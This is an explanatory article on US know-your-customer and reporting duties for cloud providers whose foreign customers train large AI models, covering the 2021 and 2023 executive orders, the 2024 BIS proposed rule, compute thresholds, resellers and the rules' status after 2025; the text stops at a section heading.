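# Customer identification and reporting duties for cloud providers whose foreign customers train large AI models

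## Rented computing power, training runs and customer checks

Customer identification and reporting duties require cloud providers, which rent out computing power, to establish who their foreign customers are and to tell the government when one of them trains a large artificial intelligence (AI) model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also runs US export controls, proposed such duties on 29 January 2024 in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, following presidential orders of 2021 and 2023. BIS was concerned that foreign hackers rent American servers and quickly replace them after an attack, which makes the hackers hard to trace. It was also concerned that they could rent enough computing power to train AI models that automate their attacks. The debate has since widened to China's access to American chips and to the most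 capable ("frontier") models in general. Some participants want providers to report large training runs, some want them to refuse certain customers, and some think the government should impose neither duty.

The service at issue is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which a customer rents processing, storage or networking and uses it to run software the customer chooses. A developer who rents ten thousand chips to run its own training program is an IaaS customer, but someone who types questions into a chatbot is not, because the provider chose the software.

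### How a developer trains a model on rented chips

A large model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model a batch of text, has it predict what comes next, and measures the error. The computer then works backwards to find how each parameter contributed to the error and adjusts the parameters slightly. It repeats this over trillions of word fragments, called tokens. The whole computation is called a training run, and it produces a file of finished parameters that the developer can copy to any other machine.

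Training a large AI model takes thousands of AI chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), running at the same time. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), an analysis of what cloud companies could do for AI regulators, explains that large runs required chips in one place, and that developers often rent because such a site costs so much to build. According to the JRC, the European Commission's in-house research service, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, the Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for its V3 model, and xAI's site in Memphis reached 100,000 H100s in July 2024. Leading runs usually last two to four months.

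A developer that rents computing power contracts for a number of chips over a period, and the provider bills by the chip-hour. The developer sends its data and program to the chips over the internet, starts the training run, and copies out the model's parameters at the end. It then no longer needs the rented machines, so the provider has its best chance of noticing a run while it is still going on.

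Several companies can be involved in supplying a developer with computing power. A seller such as Nvidia ships the chips. One company may own the building, with its power supply and cooling, while another, the cloud operator, installs the chips there and rents out time on them. Sometimes a reseller buys that time and sells it to the final customer. The 2024 proposed rule defines a foreign reseller as a non-US person who holds an account with a US provider and resells its service in this way. One firm can also fill several of these roles. Meta, for instance, runs data centres mainly for its own use.

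Only the customer knows for certain what it trained. The seller knows where it delivered the chips, the owner of the building knows how much electricity they draw, and the operator knows how many chips an account used and for how long. If the customer went through a reseller, the account may be in the reseller's name, and BIS noted in 2024 that foreign resellers might not keep track of their own customers' identities.

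### The size of a run

Regulators who want to single out large runs need a measure of size, and the usual one is the number of arithmetic operations. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of the kind that training consists of. FLOP is a quantity. FLOP/s, operations per second, is a rate, and describes how fast a chip works. The size of a run follows from four numbers:

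**size of run (FLOP) = number of chips × peak rate per chip (FLOP/s) × share of peak achieved × seconds**

The third number is needed because no chip works at full speed the whole time. Parts of it wait for data to arrive from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish. According to JRC, language-model training achieves between 20 and 60 percent of full speed.

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, give the example of an image-generating model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia A100s. That could mean 1,000 chips for 200 hours or 100 chips for 2,000 hours, either of which is 720 million chip-seconds. If each chip has a peak rate of 300 trillion FLOP/s and achieves half of it, the run comes to about 10²³ FLOP. The training run for Llama 3.1 405B was some 350 times larger, at roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by JRC's simpler estimate.

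A cloud operator already has most of the formula's inputs. It knows the chips' type and peak rate, and it counts chip-hours for billing, but it may not know what share of peak the customer achieved. For the image model, raising the assumed share from 20 to 60 percent raises the estimate from about 4 × 10²² to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. This threefold uncertainty matters mainly when the estimate is near a legal threshold.

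Another way to estimate the size of a training run is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. This method needs facts about the model that developers often treat as trade secrets. Partly for this reason, JRC recommends the chip-based count to regulators, who could check a rough version of it with the cloud provider's help. However, the chip-based count measures only how much work the chips did, so it doesn't show whether a customer used them to train a new model or to answer users' questions with a finished one.

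### Know-your-customer checks and their origin in banking

Cloud companies have traditionally asked customers for little more than a name to put on the bill. When BIS consulted the industry in 2021, respondents reported that US providers collected no uniform set of data before opening an account, though they normally required an email address and a means of payment. A know-your-customer (KYC) duty would also require providers to establish who a customer is, and who owns it, before or while serving it.

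Banks have had such duties for decades. Egan and Heim (2023) recount the history under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, the paper that set out in detail how to apply the idea to AI. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, but regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 then led to a sharp rise in reports. It also led more customers to evade the rules by splitting large sums across accounts or days to stay under the limit, a practice known as structuring.

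Identification became a general duty after the attacks of September 2001. Section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act required minimum standards for identifying anyone who opens an account, according to the Treasury Department's rule for banks. The resulting rules of May 2003 covered credit unions, securities brokers and mutual funds as well as banks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Institution Customer Identification Programs Mandated by the USA PATRIOT Act*. Each institution had to adopt a customer identification program (CIP). FFIEC's *Customer Identification Program* (2021), a chapter of the manual for US bank examiners, still instructs them to check that a bank has a written program suited to its size and type of business. BIS used the same term, and much of the same idea, for cloud providers in 2024.

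A customer can open an account through a shell company with no business of its own, so checking the name on the account does not always reveal who the customer is. Financial regulators therefore also ask for the beneficial owner, an individual who has substantial control of the company or owns at least 25 percent of it. The 2024 proposed rule applies the same test to cloud customers.

### Identifying, reporting and refusing

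People often use "KYC for cloud providers" as a name for three separate tools.

*Identification* requires the provider to find out who the customer is and keep a record. The provider need not show the government this record without a warrant or another legal demand. *Reporting* requires the provider to tell the government, without being asked, what a customer is doing, such as starting a training run above a certain size. *Licensing or refusal* determines whether the customer gets the computing power.

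Many schemes combine customer identification, reporting and limits on service. Egan and Heim would have providers identify large customers, report those that match a government list of high-risk traits, and deny service to some. The 2024 proposal included customer identification, reports on training runs, and "special measures" by which the Commerce Secretary could restrict accounts. But a government can adopt one tool without the others. *Governing Through the Cloud* distinguishes record keeping from reporting. It argues that in many cases providers should hold the information themselves and release it only under existing legal powers, but that a large training run might justify a report without a request.

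The tools also affect each other. A provider cannot turn away a customer it does not recognise, and CSET's *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, a submission to BIS from a Georgetown University research centre, makes this point about Chinese firms that might disguise themselves. The submission also lists the loss of visibility into Chinese AI development as a drawback of cutting those firms off. Refusal works against reporting because a customer that goes elsewhere leaves no records with the provider that turned it away. However, Egan and Heim observe that a provider can shut off rented access at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip after exporting it, so a government can watch first and intervene later.

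Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the conditions for chip export licences include know-your-customer (KYC) checks by the buyer to prevent unauthorised remote use.

### Why export control did not cover renting

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, were written for goods, software and technical knowledge that leave the country. In October 2008 a company asked BIS how they applied to selling computing time over the internet, and mentioned that the seller cannot see which application the customer runs. BIS (2009) replied on 13 January 2009 that providing computational capacity is not subject to the regulations, since the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. It said that the provider is ordinarily not the exporter of the results that a foreign customer takes home,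 and that the provider need not ask about the customer's nationality. Fifteen years later, BIS proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers.

The reply had limits, because a provider still exports something if it sends controlled software or unpublished technical instructions to the customer. It also needs a licence if it knows its service will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or work on chemical or biological weapons anywhere. Treasury sanctions apply separately.

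BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) dealt with programs that foreign customers use on an American server without downloading them. As in its earlier letter, BIS found no export of software, though it allowed that technology might be exported. In a legal commentary published the following month, DeButts (2014) read the opinion as completing the guidance on how companies could serve customers abroad from the cloud without export authorisation. BIS never stated a general rule that renting is not an export, and it did not discuss AI training in either letter.

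The answer became more important in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023), by the Washington think tank CNAS, pointed out that Chinese companies could still use the same chips through a cloud provider. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief on a bill in Congress meant to close this gap, describes the problem in much the same way. In general, a firm that could not buy a chip could lawfully rent it. In May 2026, Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, still described limits on cloud access as a step that US policymakers would eventually have to take. That November, BIS issued a rule limiting such access. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's client alert, the rule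 considerably narrows the old exemption but does not abolish it.

### Four meanings of "offshore"

"Offshore" training can mean that the customer, the data center or the company running it is abroad, or that even the chips come from outside the US supply chain. A government that wants information faces a different situation in each case. In the table, "US chips" means chips covered by US export rules.

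| Arrangement | Where the chips are | Who runs the cloud | What US law can most directly act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign customer in a US data centre | United States | Usually a US company | The site and the operator |
| US cloud abroad | Another country | A company whose ultimate parent is in the United States | The parent company |
| Foreign cloud on US chips | Another country | A foreign company | The sale and later transfer of the chips |
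| Foreign cloud on other chips | Another country | A foreign company | None of these |

Suppose a developer in Jakarta needs 5,000 chips for three months. If it rents them in Virginia from an American company, only the developer is abroad, and the chips and the operator are within easy reach of US authorities. If it rents from the same company's data centre in Malaysia, it is still using a US-controlled cloud, meaning one owned or run by a company whose ultimate parent is in the United States, wherever the data centres are. But the account records may then belong to a Malaysian subsidiary. In 2021, commenters were already telling BIS that a duty on US providers should not bind such subsidiaries.

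The developer could instead rent from a Malaysian-owned cloud provider that has bought Nvidia chips. The US government can attach conditions to the sale of those chips, but the provider, which knows the developer's name, has no American parent. If the provider uses Chinese chips, there may be no American company involved at all.

The location of a data centre is therefore not a reliable sign of who controls it. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026), a paper on how countries can run their own AI infrastructure, cautions that the location of data can make a country's control look greater than it is, because control also depends on ownership and supply chains. Resellers can also obscure whose machines a customer is using. The developer in Jakarta might sign with a Singaporean reseller and believe it is using a non-American cloud, while its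 program runs on an American company's machines.

The arrangements differ in visibility, meaning the US government's ability to learn that a large training run is happening, where, and for whom. The first arrangement gives the government the most obvious way to learn this, and the fourth the least. Much of the disagreement over reporting duties concerns the second, and whether the government can still find out who is training frontier models if that training moves abroad but stays on US-controlled clouds.

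## What the 2021 and 2023 orders and the 2024 proposed rule would have required

The United States first sought to identify foreign cloud customers in order to catch hackers. Donald Trump ordered customer checks in January 2021, Joe Biden added reports on AI training in October 2023, and BIS wrote both into its proposed rule of January 2024. All three steps relied on emergency powers against foreign cyberattacks. That legal basis affected which models a provider would have to report and what the government could do after receiving a report.

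### The 2021 order on foreign hackers

In *Executive Order 13984*, signed on his last full day in office, Trump (2021) directed the Commerce Secretary to propose regulations requiring American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers to verify the identity of every foreign person who obtains an account. Hackers were moving from one rented server to the next and destroying the evidence as they left, but verified records of who held each account would still give investigators a lead.

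Trump listed the records a provider should keep: the customer's name, address and national identification number, the source of payment, an email address and telephone number, and the IP addresses from which the customer used the account, with the date and time of each use. He also let the Secretary exempt providers with good security practices and restrict accounts in particular countries or for particular people. Nothing in the order concerned AI. *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* (2021), a law firm's alert published two days later, described the order's provisions as "know your customer" requirements and noted that they could expand the government's ability to track users.

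The legal basis was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. Barack Obama declared the relevant emergency in April 2015 in response to foreign cyberattacks.

Commerce had 180 days to propose the regulations and missed the deadline. In September 2021 it published a preliminary request for comments, which drew 21 responses. It still had not proposed regulations when Biden signed his own order two years later.

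### The 2023 order on training runs and resellers

Two subsections of Biden's 2023 order on AI, *Executive Order 14110*, dealt with cloud customers. Section 4.2(c) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to propose regulations requiring American providers to report whenever a foreign person does business with them to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Each report would have had to give at least the person's identity and the existence of the training run. Providers would also have had to forbid foreign resellers to resell their service unless the resellers reported such runs by their own customers to the provider, which would then pass the reports on to Commerce. Under section 4.2(d), providers would have had to make sure their foreign resellers verified customers' identities.

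In his letter notifying Congress, printed as the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden based these duties on the same emergency and act that Trump had used. That may explain why the order picked out models by their possible use in cyberattacks rather than their value to a rival's army or economy. The order covered foreign customers from every country, so providers would have reported a British company's training run on the same terms as a Chinese company's.

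Biden left the technical definition of such a model to the Commerce Secretary and supplied an interim one for use until then. A model counted if it met all of these conditions:

- Its training needs "a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations".
- The cluster, meaning the group of linked computers that trains it, has "a set of machines physically co-located in a single datacenter".
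- These are "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s". In other words, any two machines can exchange data, if necessary by way of others, over links that carry more than 100 billion bits a second.
- The cluster has "a theoretical maximum compute capacity of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second" when it trains AI.

An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak rate of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the precision commonly used for training, so a cluster needed about 100,000 of them to reach the order's threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP/s. xAI's Memphis site reached that size nine months after Biden signed the order. At 40 percent of its peak rate, such a cluster would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with roughly two-fifths of the operations and about one-sixth of the cluster speed that the order specified.

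Because a run had to meet every condition, a developer could avoid the interim definition by training for longer on a slower cluster. With 50,000 H100s, for example, it could pass 10²⁶ operations in about two months, but the cluster would be too slow to meet the definition. A developer could also avoid it by splitting a run among several smaller sites. Separately, a provider might not be able to tell whether a customer had passed these thresholds.

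### What developers and cluster owners reported about themselves

The same part of Biden's order contained other reporting duties that are easy to confuse with those of cloud providers. Section 4.2(a) required companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the models from theft, who held the parameters, and how the models performed in safety tests. The order used that term for large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping amateurs make biological weapons. Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and capacity. Biden imposed these duties under the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national defence, rather than under IEEPA.

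Section 4.2(b) set interim thresholds using the same two numbers but applied them separately. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of the cluster used. Owners had to report any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, even if it wasn't training a model. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations, but the cloud providers' duty had no such lower threshold.

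In September 2024, BIS proposed a separate rule for developers and cluster owners, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The two kinds of report would have complemented each other, because the owner of a large cluster would disclose its location and the cloud provider would disclose which foreign customers were training models on it.

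### Whom the 2024 proposal covered

BIS released the cloud proposal just as Biden's 90-day deadline expired. The proposal was not yet binding, as the law firm Steptoe explained in *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers*. BIS asked for comments by 29 April 2024 and expected to give companies up to a year to comply after it published a final rule. The law firm Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024) notes that BIS planned to put the rules in a part of the Commerce regulations separate from the export controls. The rules therefore would not have required a provider to obtain a licence before serving an ordinary foreign customer.

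The duties applied to any "US person" who offers IaaS. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. BIS expressly excluded providers' foreign subsidiaries. American resellers also counted as providers, but they could agree with the company whose service they resold to use its identification program instead of writing their own.

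BIS read "infrastructure as a service" broadly to include free trials, shared machines, whole computers rented to one customer, content delivery networks (which keep copies of websites close to their visitors) and proxy services (which relay a user's traffic). Most of these have little to do with training large models but are useful to hackers. The identification duties would have applied to rentals of any size, so a foreigner renting one small server would have gone through the same kind of check as one renting 100,000 chips.

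### Identifying the customer

Each provider would have had to write a customer identification program suited to its size, its services and their risks. The first step would have been to establish whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. If they were, the remaining rules would not have applied to the account. The provider would have had to use reasonable diligence to check a customer's claim to be a US person.

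BIS's explanation of the proposal and the draft regulation differ slightly on how much data providers would have to collect. In the explanation, BIS wrote that providers would collect a minimum set of data from every existing and prospective customer, because they could not otherwise tell foreigners from Americans. The draft regulation requires that set only for foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. For everyone else, providers would decide what information they need to determine nationality. Under either version, Americans would have had to answer some questions before opening an account.

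The minimum customer records in the 2024 proposed rule closely follow the list in Trump's 2021 order: name, address, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number, and the IP addresses from which the customer uses the account. A customer that was a company would also have had to give every name under which it does business, the country under whose law it exists, the places from which it would use the service, and the names of its beneficial owners. BIS dropped the national identification number, which Trump's order had included, because it considered such numbers too burdensome to check and unnecessary for establishing identity.

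The provider would then have had to verify the information it received from foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, normally before opening the account. It could have examined documents, used other methods of its choice, or combined them, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" that it knew the customer's true identity. For customers who failed the check, the program would have had to specify when the provider would refuse an account, allow restricted use while it investigated further, or close an existing account. It would also have had to give legitimate customers a way to resolve the problem if they failed by mistake or someone had stolen their details.

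Ownership can change after a company opens an account, so the provider would have had to require customers to report new beneficial owners and to recheck its information periodically. If a foreigner acquired a quarter of an American start-up, for example, the start-up's account would lose its exemption and the provider would have to verify it.

### Records, certification and inspection

The provider would have had to keep the identifying information, copies or descriptions of the documents it relied on, the results of its other checks, and an explanation of how it resolved any discrepancy. It would have had to keep these records for two years after the customer closed the account or last used it. BIS chose two years to give law enforcement time to request the records if it suspected the account had been used to host an attack. The provider would also have had to protect the records, for example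 with encryption, and limit access to employees who needed them.

Each provider would have kept its own customer files, but it would have had to certify its customer identification program to Commerce at the start and every year after that. The certification would have included a description of the provider's verification methods, its number of customers, a list of its foreign resellers, and the number of foreign accounts it had failed to verify, with a date for closing each of those accounts if the checks continued to fail. The provider would also have had to describe its tools for detecting cyberattacks and large training runs.

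The 2024 proposed rule would have required each provider to certify every year that it had reviewed and updated its customer identification program, and to report major changes in between. A new provider would have had to certify its program before opening its first account for a foreign customer. Commerce could have required any provider to submit a copy of its program within ten days, inspected providers it considered risky, requested audits, and told providers to correct shortcomings.

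### Resellers

The rule would have applied only to US persons, so BIS proposed to reach foreign resellers through their American suppliers. A US provider could have dealt with a foreign reseller only if the reseller had its own written identification program that met nearly the same standards. The provider would also have had to collect the information for the reseller's yearly certification, file it with Commerce, and hand over the reseller's program within ten days of a request.

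If the provider received evidence that a reseller was neglecting its program, or was making no good-faith effort to stop cyberattacks, it would have had to take steps to close the reseller's account. It would have had to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, or if continuing would increase the risk of attacks. The American provider would in effect have supervised foreign businesses that Commerce did not regulate directly. However, the reseller would have kept the real customer's file, and the American provider would not have received it automatically.

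### Exemptions

A provider could avoid the identification program by persuading the Commerce Secretary that it had a good alternative, called an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program. The provider would look for warning signs of misuse, such as suspicious identity papers or unusual account activity, and respond by questioning the customer, suspending the account or notifying the police. The provider's senior management would have to approve the program. When deciding on an exemption, the Secretary would consult the defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs, and consider whether the provider helped investigators and shared threat information with other companies. The Secretary could also exempt particular resellers or types of account, and could revoke any exemption.

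The proposed rule's exemption clause expressly leaves the duty to report AI training runs in place, according to the copy of the regulatory text in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), from AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. An exempt provider might have had to report details of a foreign customer's identity and ownership that it had not collected when the customer opened the account.

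### Special measures and penalties

Biden's order concerned only identification and reporting, but Trump's had also given the Secretary a power of refusal, and BIS included it. The Secretary could take either of two "special measures":

- Prohibit or set conditions on accounts for people in a foreign country, if a significant number of people there use American IaaS for cyberattacks or offer it to those who do.
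- Prohibit or set conditions on accounts for a particular foreign person with a pattern of such conduct.

Before acting, the Secretary had to consult other departments and consider less drastic steps, the effect on legitimate business, and any competitive disadvantage to American providers. A measure would expire after a year unless the Secretary extended it. BIS was inconsistent about when a measure would begin. It wrote in its explanation that a decision would take effect 30 days after publication, but the draft regulation would impose the measure immediately and give providers at least 180 days to comply.

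The special measures depended on evidence of cyberattacks, so a report that a foreign company was training a large model would not have been enough to cut that company off. After an inspection, Commerce could have recommended that a provider reduce the risk of foreigners training such models on its machines, or it could have reviewed the transaction under its existing powers over foreign involvement in communications technology. But the proposal did not require government approval before any training run.

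BIS proposed punishing violations with the penalties available under IEEPA. The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. A provider that failed to report a $100 million training contract could therefore have been fined up to $200 million. Wilful violations could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

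### Which training runs counted

The AI provisions, in section 7.308 of the draft regulation, would have required a report when a transaction "results or could result" in a foreign person training a large model whose "potential capabilities" could be used in cyberattacks. BIS defined such a model as one that meets the technical conditions for a dual-use foundation model, or has other "technical parameters of concern", and could aid or automate part of a cyberattack. Its examples included finding weaknesses in software, choosing targets, tricking people into revealing passwords and similar information, and spreading disinformation.

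A provider could hardly apply this definition alone, because nobody knows before training what a model will be able to do. BIS therefore planned to publish technical conditions in later interpretive rules and update them as the technology changed. A model that met the conditions would automatically fall under the definition. BIS wrote that the conditions might include a computing power threshold, but it did not include a number in the draft regulation. Biden's interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations remained available under his order until the Secretary replaced it. BIS could have adjusted the threshold quickly, since US agencies can usually issue interpretive rules without first inviting public comment. It also meant that companies had to comment on the reporting duty in 2024 without knowing how many training runs it would cover.

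BIS illustrated the duty with four cases. In the simplest, a foreign company signs an agreement with an American provider to train a model that meets the conditions. In another, an American company invests in a foreign one, partly with credits for its own cloud service, and has reason to believe the foreign company will use them to train such a model. Large technology companies often invest in AI developers this way, and BIS made clear that such an investment could trigger a report.

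In the other two cases, an American company trains a model for a foreign client. If the model doesn't meet the conditions at first but adjustments during training cause it to meet them, the duty to report begins at that point. If the company uses computers in someone else's building, the company has to report, not the building's owner.

### The knowledge standard

A provider would have had to report only when it had "knowledge" of such a transaction. BIS took the definition from its export regulations, where knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS can infer that awareness from a company's conscious disregard or deliberate avoidance of the facts, so a provider could not have avoided the reporting duty by telling its sales staff not to ask why a customer wanted 100,000 chips.

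Short of such wilful blindness, the proposal did not specify how much a provider must do to find out. It did not explicitly tell providers to monitor customers' computing, though the yearly certification was to cover the tools a provider used to detect training runs. In its comments on enforcement, BIS also wrote of transactions that a provider "knows or should know" about, which could suggest a stricter standard. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted in *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued* that providers themselves would have to judge whether a customer might be training a covered model. BIS asked for advice on warning signs that could create a presumption that a customer was doing so, but did not propose any.

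### What a report contained and when it was due

The first half of a report identified the customer. It contained much the same information as the provider collected when opening an account, together with the ultimate beneficial owner and the place from which the request for training came. The second half described the run:

- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and completion dates
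- training practices, including the type of AI chip
- precautions against theft of the finished parameters
- security breaches in the past four years that had exposed a model's parameters or source code, or caused other major damage

A provider could have estimated the number of operations from its own billing data, but it would probably have had to ask the customer about past breaches and how the customer protected its models. The list did not include the model's purpose, training data or safety test results.

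More surprisingly, the list omitted the data centre's location. Commerce would have learned where the customer's request came from but not necessarily where the chips were. For runs on very large sites in the United States, it could have checked the cluster owners' separate reports. It could also have asked the provider, which would then have had 15 days to reply.

A provider had to report its own customer's training run within 15 days of the transaction or of learning that the run was covered. A foreign reseller had the same 15 days to report to its American provider, which had to send the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. The provider had to certify that each report was true and complete, and correct any error within 15 days of discovering it. If a reseller failed to report and did not correct the failure after a warning, the provider had to suspend service to the reseller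 until it gave adequate assurances.

Signing a contract could count as the reportable transaction, so Commerce might have received a report before training started. For a run lasting two to four months, it would normally have received the report in time to ask questions before the run ended.

### The number of firms and the cost

BIS estimated that the rule could affect between 25 and 1,837 American firms. The lower figure covers a core group of providers that sell directly to customers, in a market that BIS described as dominated by four large companies. The upper figure adds all 1,812 firms that the Census Bureau counted as telecommunications resellers in 2020, although BIS acknowledged that most of them probably do not resell cloud services. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expected the rule to affect a comparatively narrow group, mainly the largest cloud companies, some data centre operators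 and some providers of core internet services.

The cost estimates ranged just as widely, from $270,672 to $171.7 million for all firms together, with one-off costs spread over ten years. That averages about $11,000 to $93,000 per potentially affected firm. BIS could not count the foreign resellers because providers keep that information confidential, so it assumed that about half of all providers had at least one. It did not put a monetary value on the benefits.

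Some of BIS's smaller estimates look too low. BIS allowed an average of 20 minutes to identify and verify a customer and keep the record, and another 20 minutes to report a training run. The second estimate seems too short for a report that traces ultimate owners, estimates operations and covers four years of security breaches. An underestimate here would not change the total cost much, since very few foreign customers were likely to reach 10²⁶ operations. Most of the expense would have come from setting up and maintaining the identification programs, which would have applied to customers of every size.

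### A training run through a reseller

Suppose the developer in Jakarta rents from a Singaporean reseller that has its own account with an American provider in Virginia. The developer wants 120,000 chips in one data centre for 60 days. Each chip has a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the cluster can perform up to 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second. At 40 percent of that rate, the run would total about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Assuming the links between the chips are fast enough and BIS is still using Biden's interim definition, the run is reportable.

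The developer signs the contract on 1 March, tells the reseller what it plans to train, and starts on 15 March. The following table shows what would have happened under the proposed rule.

| When | Who acts | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Before opening the developer's account | Singaporean reseller | Verify the developer and its beneficial owners, and keep the records |
| By 16 March | Singaporean reseller | Report the developer's identity and the details of the run to the American provider |
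| By 31 March | American provider | Send the reseller's report to Commerce |
| Within 15 days of any request | American provider | Answer Commerce's further questions |

The developer files nothing with Commerce under these rules. If the reseller and the provider both wait until their last day, Commerce learns of the run 16 days after it starts, with about six weeks of training left. The American provider might have to report sooner. It can see that one account is using 120,000 chips, and if this gives it knowledge of the run from the beginning, its own 15-day limit arguably applies and it has to report by 16 March.

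The timetable works less well if the developer lies. Suppose it claims that it will use the chips to answer users' questions with a finished model, and the reseller discovers the truth on 20 April. The reseller then has until 5 May to report. But the provider's 30 days run from the transaction. If that means the contract of 1 March, they ended on 31 March, before either company knew there was anything to report. BIS addressed plans that change after signing, which can make an ordinary transaction reportable later. It did not explain how to count the days when the customer had concealed a reportable run from the start.

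## What happened to these requirements from 2025 onward

The 2024 proposal had not been finalized when Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. That day he revoked Biden's AI order, which included the instruction to collect reports on foreign training runs. His own 2021 order on customer identification remained in force. BIS has since relied mainly on conditions on the sale of particular chips, and some of these conditions limit how cloud companies may rent the chips out.

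### The revocation of Biden's AI order

Trump's Executive Order 14148 revoked the instructions for Commerce to make American providers report foreign customers' large training runs and to make foreign resellers pass on such reports. It also revoked the interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations and the instruction to collect reports from AI developers and the owners of large clusters. Cloud providers did not have to change anything, because BIS had never put their duties into force.

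In another order, reprinted by the trade-law website CustomsMobile, Trump told officials to look for actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new administration's AI policy. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so. The reports on AI training in the 2024 proposal look like an obvious candidate for this review, since BIS proposed them because of Biden's order.

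The administration later addressed what the government should know about advanced models in an executive order of June 2026, but did not create a duty to report. *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters, describes the order's framework for access to advanced models as voluntary.

### The surviving basis for customer identification

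The 2021 order, Order 13984, depends on the emergency over foreign cyberattacks that Obama declared in 2015, which the president has to renew every year. The renewal notices are the best evidence that the order is still in force. In his notice of 27 March 2025, Trump (2025) listed the orders issued under the emergency and marked Biden's AI order as revoked, but not Order 13984. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), dated 24 March 2026, does the same and extends the emergency for another year. Neither notice explicitly says that Order 13984 remains in force, but if it had been revoked, they would probably have marked that too.

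Trump also left it unchanged in June 2025, when he signed an order revising earlier cybersecurity policy. That order amended Obama's 2015 order and one of Biden's from January 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *Trump Administration Cyber Executive Order Revises Prior Administrations’ Requirements* (2025).

A presidential order therefore still supports the 2024 proposal's identification requirements but not its reporting requirements. The two sets of requirements also have separate origins. Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal rulemaking, recorded that BIS sent a draft to the White House for review on 16 August 2023, two and a half months before Biden signed his AI order. The government's description of the rule that autumn mentioned identity checks, exemptions and special measures, and cited only Trump's order. BIS apparently added the training reports during the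 White House review, which lasted until January 2024.

BIS could probably remove the training reports from the proposed rule and finalize the rest. It would need to edit the proposal's statement of purpose, which, as reproduced by AGORA, cites both Trump's and Biden's orders. The definitions would be less of a problem because Biden's order, in the text published by the White House, took its cloud terms from Trump's.

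Rules for resellers would be harder to justify. Biden's order explicitly told Commerce to make foreign resellers verify their customers, so that part of the identification scheme has also lost its clearest legal basis. Commerce might rely instead on section 7 of Trump's order, which lets it issue any regulations necessary for the order's purposes. It could make the same argument for training reports by claiming that they help prevent cyberattacks. But section 7 would be a much less secure basis than a direct instruction from the president, particularly after the president had withdrawn such an instruction.

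Order 13984 does not bind cloud providers by itself, so until BIS issues a final rule, an American provider has no duty under the order to check a foreign customer's identity.

### The unclear status of the 2024 proposal

It is unclear whether BIS still intends to finish the proposal (tracking number 0694-AJ35). AGORA listed it as proposed, based on a copy from March 2025. No final rule or withdrawal notice is known to have followed.

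Agencies normally disclose their plans in the Unified Agenda, the government's list of planned regulations. *The 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank American Action Forum, explains the list's categories. An agency expects to act on "active" rules within 12 months and on "long-term" rules later. "Completed" actions include rules that the agency has withdrawn since the last edition. The administration published one edition in September 2025 and the next on 3 July 2026. Neither is known to contain an entry for the customer identification rule, but that does not establish that BIS dropped it.

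There is also weak evidence that the rule is idle. A final version would normally go to the White House for review, as the earlier drafts did, but Chemical Facility Security News has no post about Order 13984 after January 2024. However, a proposed rule does not expire, so BIS could still return to it.

### The cloud conditions in the AI Diffusion Rule

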